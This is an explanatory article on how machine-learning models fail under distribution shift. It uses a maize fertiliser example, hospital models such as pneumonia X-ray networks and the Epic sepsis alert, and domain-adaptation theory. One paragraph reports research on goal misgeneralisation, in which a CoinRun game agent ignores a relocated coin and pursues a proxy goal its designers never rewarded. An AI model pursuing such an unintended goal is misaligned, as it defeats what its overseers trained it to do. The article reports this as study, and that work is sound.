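# How AI systems fail outside their training conditions, and why they predict the effects of fundamental change poorly

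## What it means for a model to work inside and outside its training conditions

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the formula's outputs match recorded examples, such as past scans and their diagnoses, or past weather conditions and the weather that followed. The trained model takes a new case and returns a prediction. Such models now read X-rays, steer taxis and forecast storms, and many do so very well when new cases resemble the training examples. When conditions change, the same models can fail badly, often with no sign in the output that the prediction is unreliable.

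The range and mix of situations in the examples is the model's training distribution. A new case is in-distribution if it is like the training data, and out-of-distribution if it is unlike them in a way that matters to the task. (A photograph from a Tuesday is new to a model whose training photographs all date from Mondays, but the difference is harmless.)

People often group together failures with different causes when they conclude that AI cannot predict the effects of a fundamental change, or that it cannot think of a method absent from its data. Farming is a convenient example for separating these failures because the quantities are simple (fertiliser applied and maize harvested) and researchers have tested yield models in enough ways to show where they fail.

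### Fitting to the past

Suppose an analyst has records from n fields, each with some inputs x (fertiliser dose, soil, rainfall) and a yield y. Fitting a model means choosing, from some family of formulas f, the one with the smallest average error on those records. The usual choice is the average squared error:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

This average over the records stands in for an average over all the fields that the records could have come from. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the larger average as

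∫ p(x) [ ∫ ℓ(y, f(x)) p(y|x) dy ] dx

Here p(x) is how common each kind of field is, p(y|x) is the spread of yields on fields of that kind, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The p(x) at the front weights the error on each kind of field by how often that kind turns up. A kind that never turns up has weight zero, so even an absurd prediction for it adds nothing to the overall error.

### What a held-out test measures

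A flexible enough formula can memorise its records, so analysts hold back some of them, fit the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time. The held-out fields have the same p(x) and the same p(y|x) as the others, so the score estimates the integral above, usually well. The score does not measure how the model would perform on fields from another source, because none of those fields enter the calculation. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, cross-validation within one data set will not detect a shift, and detecting one requires comparing different data sets.

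Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, compared predictions inside and outside the training conditions for 6,404 maize fields in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The models used satellite images and, in some cases, rainfall figures. They were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average of the test fields, and negative for anything worse. On randomly chosen held-out fields, nine combinations of inputs and fitting method scored between 0.17 and 0.30. When Adjei held out a whole country instead, all nine scored between −0.09 and −0.03. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, and a model trained on four countries had little information about the average in the fifth. The Nigerian figures, which came from regional statistics rather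 than individual fields, do not appear to explain the negative scores, because scores got worse without Nigeria in a check on one set of inputs.

A model can do much worse on one test than another even when changed conditions are not the main reason. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, report a model whose R² fell from 0.994 on a random split to −0.20 when they held out whole years. Most of the drop came from duplicated data. A faulty merge had repeated each of 46 independent observations nine times, producing a table of 414 rows, and the random split put copies of the same harvest in both the training and test data. On a longer table that they rebuilt from United Nations figures, a straight line through each crop's past yields had a typical error of 0.29 tonnes per hectare, while the learned models without access to the calendar year had errors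 of 0.84 to 1.06. The straight line was a baseline, a simple method that a complex model must beat to show that it learned something useful.

In the same project, a classifier that told healthy maize leaves from diseased ones scored 99.87% on held-out images from its own collection. Asif and colleagues then tested it on a second collection, after removing every near-duplicate of a training image, and it still detected 96.4% of 336 diseased leaves. A held-out score gives no grounds for expecting either success or collapse on images from elsewhere.

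Even when a model is tested on years later than those it was trained on, its overall score can make it look better than it is. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared five families of models on maize and wheat in more than 12,000 regions, always training on earlier years and forecasting the next. The models were much better at predicting which regions would have higher yields than others than at predicting whether a given year would be good or bad. Lasting differences between regions make up most of the variation in yields, so a model can score well overall and still miss a drought year, when a famine-relief agency needs the forecast. The learned models did predict year-to-year change markedly better than simple baselines.

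### Shifts in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, farmers might start using heavier doses of fertiliser on land that responds to it exactly as before.

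In a label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome looks the same. Suppose a brown spot appears on 90% of diseased leaves and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of all leaves are diseased, half of the spotted leaves are diseased. If only 1% of all leaves are diseased, about 8% of the spotted leaves are diseased, so a classifier that calls every spotted leaf diseased mislabels eleven out of every twelve.

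In a concept shift, the relation p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.

Real shifts usually combine these types. Rwanda differs from Nigeria in weather, soil and average harvest, and probably also in what a given shade of green in a satellite image indicates about the grain below. The three names also describe only how the statistics changed, not why, and the cause matters more to someone deciding what to do about a field. An invented farm illustrates this.

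### Step 1: a dose beyond the range

Let the true maize yield, in tonnes per hectare, be

3 + 0.08N − 0.0003N²

where N is the dose of nitrogen fertiliser in kilograms per hectare. Yield climbs to a peak of about 8.3 tonnes near 133 kg and then falls. The shape is realistic enough: a field trial in *Precise irrigation water and nitrogen management improve water and nitrogen use efficiencies* gave 3.806 + 0.0561N − 0.0002N² for maize.

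Every farmer in the records used between 0 and 100 kg. An analyst fits a straight line and, if the doses are evenly spread, gets 3.5 + 0.05N. Within that range the line is off by at most 0.5 tonnes, and typically by about 0.2. Errors that small would be hidden by the ordinary variation between fields, so the line would pass a test on held-out records. But at 250 kg it predicts 16.0 tonnes, when the true yield is 4.25.

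Extrapolation is prediction for inputs beyond the range covered by the training data. It is narrower than out-of-distribution prediction, and researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined test sets made of chemical or structural groups missing from the training data, and found that many of them lay inside the region the training data covered. Good scores on those tests showed that the models could interpolate, which means filling gaps between known points.

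The error on the farm also makes the fertiliser advice wrong. According to *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, the most profitable dose is the one at which another kilogram of nitrogen brings just enough extra maize to cover its cost. A straight-line model has no such dose because it predicts another 50 kg of maize for every kilogram of nitrogen, however much has already been applied. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs less than the price of 50 kg of maize, the model's recommended dose is therefore unlimited.

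Fitting the line to records from a different range does not fix the problem. If all the farmers had used between 100 and 200 kg, the best line would have been 9.5 − 0.01N, and the advice would have been to cut back, even though the soil, crop and fitting method were the same. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the best straight-line approximation depends on p(x) unless the true relationship is itself a straight line. This is how a pure covariate shift can hurt a model.

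Unlike a straight line, a neural network can bend to fit almost any curve inside the range of its training data. Beyond that range, no data forces another bend, so the network extends its last linear piece indefinitely or settles to a constant, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes. More data inside the range places the bends more accurately but does not improve the fit outside it.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains whatever network is used, because for any finite range there are infinitely many processes that agree as closely as one likes inside it and diverge outside it. The paper also limits how reliably data can distinguish between two candidate curves. Suppose the curves differ by ε on average within the range, and there are n records with random noise of size σ. No test that uses only those records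 can guarantee picking the right curve with a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the farm's straight line and its true curve, ε is about 0.22 tonnes. With 25 fields and noise of 1 tonne, the limit is 71%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 400 fields it rises to 99%, so enough data can show that the straight line is wrong. The same data would not rule out curves that match the true one more closely inside the range, and those curves may be just as far from it at 250 kg.

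In one experiment, two networks of identical design learned a sine wave over one full cycle, both with a training error of 0.3%. One received the raw number x as input. The other received sin x and cos x, which built in the assumption that the function repeats. Over the next cycle, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. So extrapolation is possible, but here it depended on an assumption that came from the researchers rather than the data. A large pretrained model may already contain such an assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine wave from raw values with an error of only 8.9%. When the data came from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine over that cycle and then diverges sharply, TimesFM still predicted a sine wave, with an error of almost 100%.

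Agronomists met this problem long before they used neural networks. In *Comparison of Models for Describing; Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Fertilizer*, Cerrato and Blackmer (1990) fitted five common curves to trials with ten nitrogen doses each. All five fitted equally well by R² and agreed on the maximum yield, but their estimates of the most profitable dose ranged from 128 to 379 kg per hectare. Further analysis favoured a curve that levels off over the plain quadratic, which is the shape of the invented farm's curve. A little data from outside the training range usually helps most. At 150 kg, the farm's straight line predicts 11.0 tonnes and the true yield is 8.25, so a few plots at that dose would do more to identify the right curve than thousands of further records below 100 kg.

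### Step 2: a dose that somebody else sets

A simpler version of the farm example has just two doses, low and high, and two kinds of soil, good and poor. Half the fields have good soil. Farmers put the high dose on 80% of the good fields and 20% of the poor ones. Yield is 4 tonnes, plus 4 for good soil, plus 1 for a high dose.

| Fields | Share with good soil | Average yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
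| Farmer chose the high dose | 80% | 8.2 |
| Farmer chose the low dose | 20% | 4.8 |
| Every field put on the high dose | 50% | 7.0 |
| Every field put on the low dose | 50% | 6.0 |

In the records, high-dose fields yield an average of 3.4 tonnes more than low-dose fields. Fertiliser accounts for 1 tonne of the difference, and soil accounts for the other 2.4, because high-dose fields are much more likely to have good soil. A model given only the dose will predict 8.2 tonnes for high-dose fields and 4.8 for low-dose fields, and these predictions will be right on average for held-out fields from the same farms.

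Then the government subsidises fertiliser and every field gets the high dose. The naive forecast is an average yield of 8.2 tonnes, but the result is 7.0. Since the average before the subsidy was 6.5, the actual gain is 0.5 tonnes instead of the predicted 1.7. The data already included the high dose, even on poor soil, where a fifth of the fields received it.

The model answered a different question from the one the government had. Setting a variable from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take, is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for it, do(X = x), which means that something forces X to the value x whatever would normally have determined it. In that notation, with X for the dose and Y for the yield:

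E[Y | X = high] = 8.2, but E[Y | do(X = high)] = 7.0

The expression on the left averages over the fields whose farmers chose a high dose, and the one on the right averages over all fields with the high dose imposed. Both averages depend on the same mechanism, meaning the process in the world that turns causes into outcomes, as opposed to the correlations that process leaves in data. On this farm the mechanism is the rule "4, plus 4, plus 1", and the subsidy does not change it.

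If the records include soil, the analyst can use them to recover the right answer. High-dose fields yield 9 tonnes on good soil and 5 on poor, and weighting these by the share of each soil among all fields gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.0. This works only if soil alone influences both the dose and the yield, which the analyst cannot confirm from the records. Assigning doses at random would instead remove the link between soil and dose. However, randomised trials are small and scarce, while satellite data cover whole regions but show only what farmers chose to do. *Combining randomized field experiments with observational satellite data to assess the benefits* (2021) describes a method that uses both, to keep the wide coverage of the satellite data while avoiding some of their bias.

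The subsidy changed nothing about the plants or the soil, but it looks like a concept shift if we consider only the dose column, because the average yield at a high dose fell from 8.2 to 7.0. In a structural change, by contrast, the mechanism itself changes, so relations found in past data stop holding. Maize in the American Midwest is a real example. *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* (Roepke, 2025) reports that the most profitable nitrogen dose there rose by about 1.2% a year from 1991 to 2021, mainly because wetter springs washed more nitrogen away and higher yields took more out of the soil. The study's abstract, in Iowa State University's *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications*, puts the rise at 2.7 kg per hectare a year, or some 80 kg over the three decades. Researchers had believed that the dose fluctuated from year to year around a fixed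 level, but Michael Castellano, one of the study's researchers, said farmers knew it was increasing before the researchers did.

Whether such a change counts as structural depends partly on which inputs the model includes. In a model with dose as its only input, the relationship between dose and yield changed over time. With spring rainfall and crop variety as inputs too, much of the same history might have counted as a covariate shift, and the model's predictions might have been more accurate. An intervention can also cause a structural change, as when people change their behaviour in response to a policy, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

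### Step 3: a method that nobody on the farm has used

Suppose, finally, that every field in the records grows only maize, with no crop rotation. The farm's system searches for the best plan, but the only plans it can find are doses of fertiliser. A system's option set is the set of actions or designs it can consider, and this system's option set does not include rotation.

Adding a "rotation" column would not help by itself, because every entry would be "no" and a model can't learn anything from a column that never varies. Asif and colleagues dropped rainfall from their Punjab table because it was 494 mm in every row. So the system can't propose rotation, and it can't predict what rotation would do if a farmer proposed it.

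Nobody could extrapolate the answer from the maize records either, because rotation changes the dose-yield curve itself. In Iowa trials in *Maximum soil organic carbon storage in Midwest U.S. cropping systems*, the dose that gave the highest yield was on average 16% larger for maize after maize than for maize after soybean. Rotation can also raise or lower food output, depending on which crops it includes and how the forage is used. Vico, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally rich crop rotations increase calorie and macronutrient outputs across Europe*, pooled 16 long-running experiments. After five years, rotations with three types of crop, such as cereals, legumes and oil or root crops, gave 85% more calories than cereal monoculture had given at the start, provided that their forage went to dairy cows. If the forage went to beef or biofuel, the gain became a loss. Rotations with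 only two types gave 28% fewer calories than monoculture of the same age.

One response is to deliberately widen the range of options. *State spaces for agriculture* (Runck, Streed and colleagues, 2023) proposes describing whole farm designs in a form that a computer can search, including designs nobody has ever observed, limited only by what is biologically and physically possible. A program would move from one design to another, use crop and soil models to estimate the losses and gains from each change, and select the most promising designs for agronomists to test in field trials. In the paper's example, an experiment in the western Corn Belt, seven annual crops allow 721 possible rotations of up to four years, but the experiment has room for only five.

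This is a proposal, and Runck and colleagues do not report a search that found a better farm. It does show that a system can propose an option without being able to predict its effects. A computer can quickly list all 721 rotations, but ranking them requires a model of how one crop affects the next, and the continuous-maize records do not contain that knowledge. The list is also limited to seven crops that someone chose, so searching it cannot find an orchard. A language model trained on agronomy textbooks would readily suggest rotation, so which options fall outside the set differs greatly between systems.

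Fixing one of the three failures on this farm can leave the others in place. Plots at 150 kg would correct the straight line. A million more fields with farmer-chosen doses would not change the misleading gap of 3.4 tonnes. A complete soil survey would close that gap but would not bring anyone closer to planting soybeans. Outside an invented example, the failures tend to occur together and be described as a single problem of AI and the unexpected. The cases that follow, beginning in hospitals, make it possible to separate them.

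## Medical models that failed in hospitals other than their own

Each hospital has its own mix of patients, scanners and record-keeping habits, and a model trained on its records learns from all of them. Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospital cannot separate what it learned about disease from what it learned about the hospital. Radiology researchers mostly relied on such tests until 2018, when Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They believed their study was the first to test whether neural networks for radiology work on images from other hospitals.

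### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested them only on images not used in training. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

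| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did clearly worse on the other hospital's images than on images from their own. Their performance dropped less on the Indiana images, and those drops could have been due to chance, since only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

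The score of 0.931 is harder to understand. The network trained on both hospitals' images was hardly better at Mount Sinai than the network trained only on Mount Sinai's images, and slightly worse at the NIH than the network trained only on the NIH's. Yet it scored far higher on the two sets of images combined than on either set alone.

The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. Someone who knew only which hospital each image came from could rate every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so if we pair an image that shows pneumonia with one that doesn't, this method ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of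 those right. That gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this method, which ignores the X-ray itself, and got 0.861.

A network can easily identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 images from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which differs between sites. Masking the token would not have hidden the source. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source as the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

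This shows that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683. The imbalance plainly inflated the score on the two hospitals' images, but the Indiana figures are too uncertain to prove that it made the network worse there.

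The AUC also doesn't measure what share of a model's alarms are correct, which matters to doctors. With the alarm set at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of the Mount Sinai network's alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. Most of that drop was due to label shift. Pneumonia was so much rarer at the NIH that the share would have fallen to about 2% even if the network's error rates had stayed the same. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from record-keeping, because the Mount Sinai labels included cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

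Building a separate model for each hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

### How a shortcut forms

The hospital's identity was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses a toy example with pictures of stars and moons to show how a network comes to depend on a shortcut.

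In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to sort these pictures correctly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. Training only checks whether the answers match the labels, so it cannot distinguish between these rules. A network learns whichever rule its design makes easiest, which for this simple network was position. The held-out pictures had the same layout, so the network passed the test. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used this shortcut.

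The X-ray networks could also rely on a shortcut. In the training images, pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, and the marks of each hospital were easy to detect. The held-out images came from the same hospitals, so the shortcut worked on them too. More images from those hospitals would not have removed it, much as more records of farmer-chosen doses would not have separated the effect of fertiliser from that of soil. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcuts.

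Some shortcuts work on records from any hospital but don't help doctors diagnose new patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that had learned to look for tubes could score well on records from anywhere. But Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department it might miss the patients who still need the diagnosis, because they have not yet had a tube inserted.

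AI systems that take actions show the same pattern. CoinRun is a video game in which a player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The problem can be hard to see from the number of coins collected, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.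 Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

### Equal scores, different models

The design of the star-and-moon network determined which rule it learned. Which rule a network learns can also depend on chance, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. They trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values, and then tested all the copies under changed conditions.

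Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test, but their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers also compared the risk estimates of two copies. These estimates were about equally reliable for every familiar camera type, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

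The most detailed medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition with a blood test, which most patients have in the morning as part of a routine set. Patients whose doctors are worried about them may have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test is therefore a clue to what the staff already suspect, but it also depends on how each hospital organises its rounds.

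D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that had nearly equal scores on held-out data. They then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and began to differ more from one version to another. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed many decisions about whether to raise an alarm, mostly for different patients in each version.

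Underspecification and the X-ray shortcut call for different responses. In the X-ray study, using clues to the hospital raised a network's score on held-out data from the hospitals it was trained on, so a developer who picked the highest score would reject a network that ignored those clues. In the kidney study, a version trained without the time of day scored just as well as the others, so the usual test gave developers no reason to prefer it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests designed around the conditions in which a model will be used, and warn that a result for one trained copy may not hold for another copy of the same design.

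### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases that it caught) was 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had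 not received antibiotics in time.

The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 partly reflects a different method of evaluation, not only the move between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

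The difference in definitions also matters because the first Epic model included antibiotics among its inputs. An order for antibiotics is a very good predictor of a later bill for sepsis, but it only reflects a decision doctors have already made. Like the chest tube, it can predict well on past records from any hospital and still do little to help doctors treat patients. Other outside tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

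Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, unlike the first version, and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports its performance over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally first. The AUCs were 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. This time the developer's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate.

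False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model has no reliable score in the first hour for patients without a blood count. Doctors were receiving the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was, but the effect was probably small because the number of sepsis cases did not rise noticeably after the new version arrived.

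In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and tested it on 198,494 later visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

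With the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. The overall figure for that definition is higher partly because it includes a large group who went home from the emergency department and almost never had sepsis. Mixing groups with very different rates raises an AUC, as it did for the X-rays. The AUC was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. So the model still had some ability to warn doctors before they acted, though less than the overall figure suggests.

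### Current models and local repair

Models often lose accuracy at new hospitals, but the size of the loss varies widely. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUC or more.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) tested models that predict which intensive-care patients will die or need to return, exchanging them between three Dutch hospitals. At the Amsterdam University Medical Center, a model trained on the hospital's own patients had an AUC of 0.765, while models from the other two hospitals scored 0.697 and 0.705. A model trained on pooled data from those two scored only 0.711. But at the Maasstad hospital, the OLVG hospital's model did almost as well as Maasstad's own (0.705 against 0.709), whereas Maasstad's model scored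 0.05 lower than OLVG's own at OLVG. According to the study, this is because OLVG's patients include the kinds of people that Maasstad treats. If so, Maasstad's patients were in-distribution for OLVG's model, but many OLVG patients were out-of-distribution for Maasstad's.

Models for some tasks transfer well between hospitals. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025), a model trained at one Boston hospital did about as well at another as it had in cross-validation, though training at the second and testing at the first gave worse results. The model used doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and medications, which probably indicate heart failure fairly directly at any hospital.

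The simplest repair is local recalibration, which leaves the model as it is and resets how its scores translate into risks or alarms. Even a locally tuned model can need this, as the Epic thresholds show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its patients with sepsis. But this kind of recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't correct a poor ranking.

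Training on local patients can improve the ranking. In the Dutch study, Amsterdam's own model beat the two imported ones by 0.06 to 0.07. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (2025), models for appendicitis in children did worse at a second hospital, and retraining showed promise for restoring their performance.

In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds cases of self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the software catches most cases with few false alarms. It scored 0.84 both on held-out notes from the Melbourne hospital where they had developed it and on notes from the following four years. At a regional hospital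 150 km outside the city, it scored 0.78. Nurses there described cases in different words, and more of the cases involved swallowing medication.

To retrain the software for a new hospital, experts must first label that hospital's notes by hand. Rozova and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, or at most about 6,300 hours for the regional hospital's 316,877 notes. Nobody has yet measured how much of the Epic model's improvement came from local training, because all four health systems in the 2026 study ran the new version only after tuning it.

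Monitoring can show a hospital when to retrain a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) describes a system for seven Toronto hospitals that compares incoming data with the training data and does not require patient outcomes. In tests on the records of 143,049 patients, it detected changes in patients' backgrounds, where they had been admitted from and their laboratory tests. Updating the model whenever the system detected a shift significantly improved predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

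A hospital can detect a shift without knowing patients' outcomes, but it needs those outcomes to retrain the model and to check that the new one is better. A hospital adopting a model from elsewhere usually has years of suitable records, but at the start of an epidemic it has none for the new disease and must either rely on the old model for a while or switch it off. Some researchers therefore try to train models that withstand such changes without any local data.

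## Training methods meant to survive a change of conditions, and how they fared in tests

A hospital can retrain a model on labelled examples from its own patients. In a large body of work, much of it from 2015 to 2020, researchers tried to do without such examples by changing how the original model learns. Their methods train the model to rely on patterns that hold across several hospitals, countries or camera types, in the hope that the same patterns will hold in the next one. The methods did well in the experiments that introduced them, but when researchers compared them on equal terms in 2020, ordinary training did about as well.

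### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a classifier trained in one setting (the source) can do in another (the target). One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new user, who receives different mail. For any classifier h in the family under consideration,

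ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A filter's error on the target mail is at most the sum of its error on the source mail, a distance between the two kinds of mail, and the combined error of the best single filter for both. A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The distance d is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. An analyst can estimate d without knowing which messages are spam. Roughly speaking, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old mail from new, and the worse it does, the smaller the distance.

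The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the family can reach. If the new user wants the newsletters that everybody else marks as spam, λ is large. Measuring λ requires target labels, which the analyst lacks, so in practice people assume it is small.

A year later, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gave a proof of failure, which an upper limit can't provide. In one of its examples, with 100 points of each kind, the source points sit at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 199 on a line, all labelled 0. The target points sit at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 198, all labelled 1. The classifiers are simple cut-offs, which output 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. A cut-off that is perfect on the source gets at least 99 of the 100 target points wrong.

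The whole problem here is that λ is 0.99. The usual checks make the case look easy. No position has two different labels, so it counts as a pure covariate shift, and the points interleave so closely that ½d is only 0.01. The analyst can't detect the high λ from the data, because the labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples would have been the same if every target label had been 0.

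The general theorem covers every algorithm that has only those two kinds of data. Even under covariate shift, neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success. The same paper examines reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. It describes tasks that look identical in the training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly worsens it on another.

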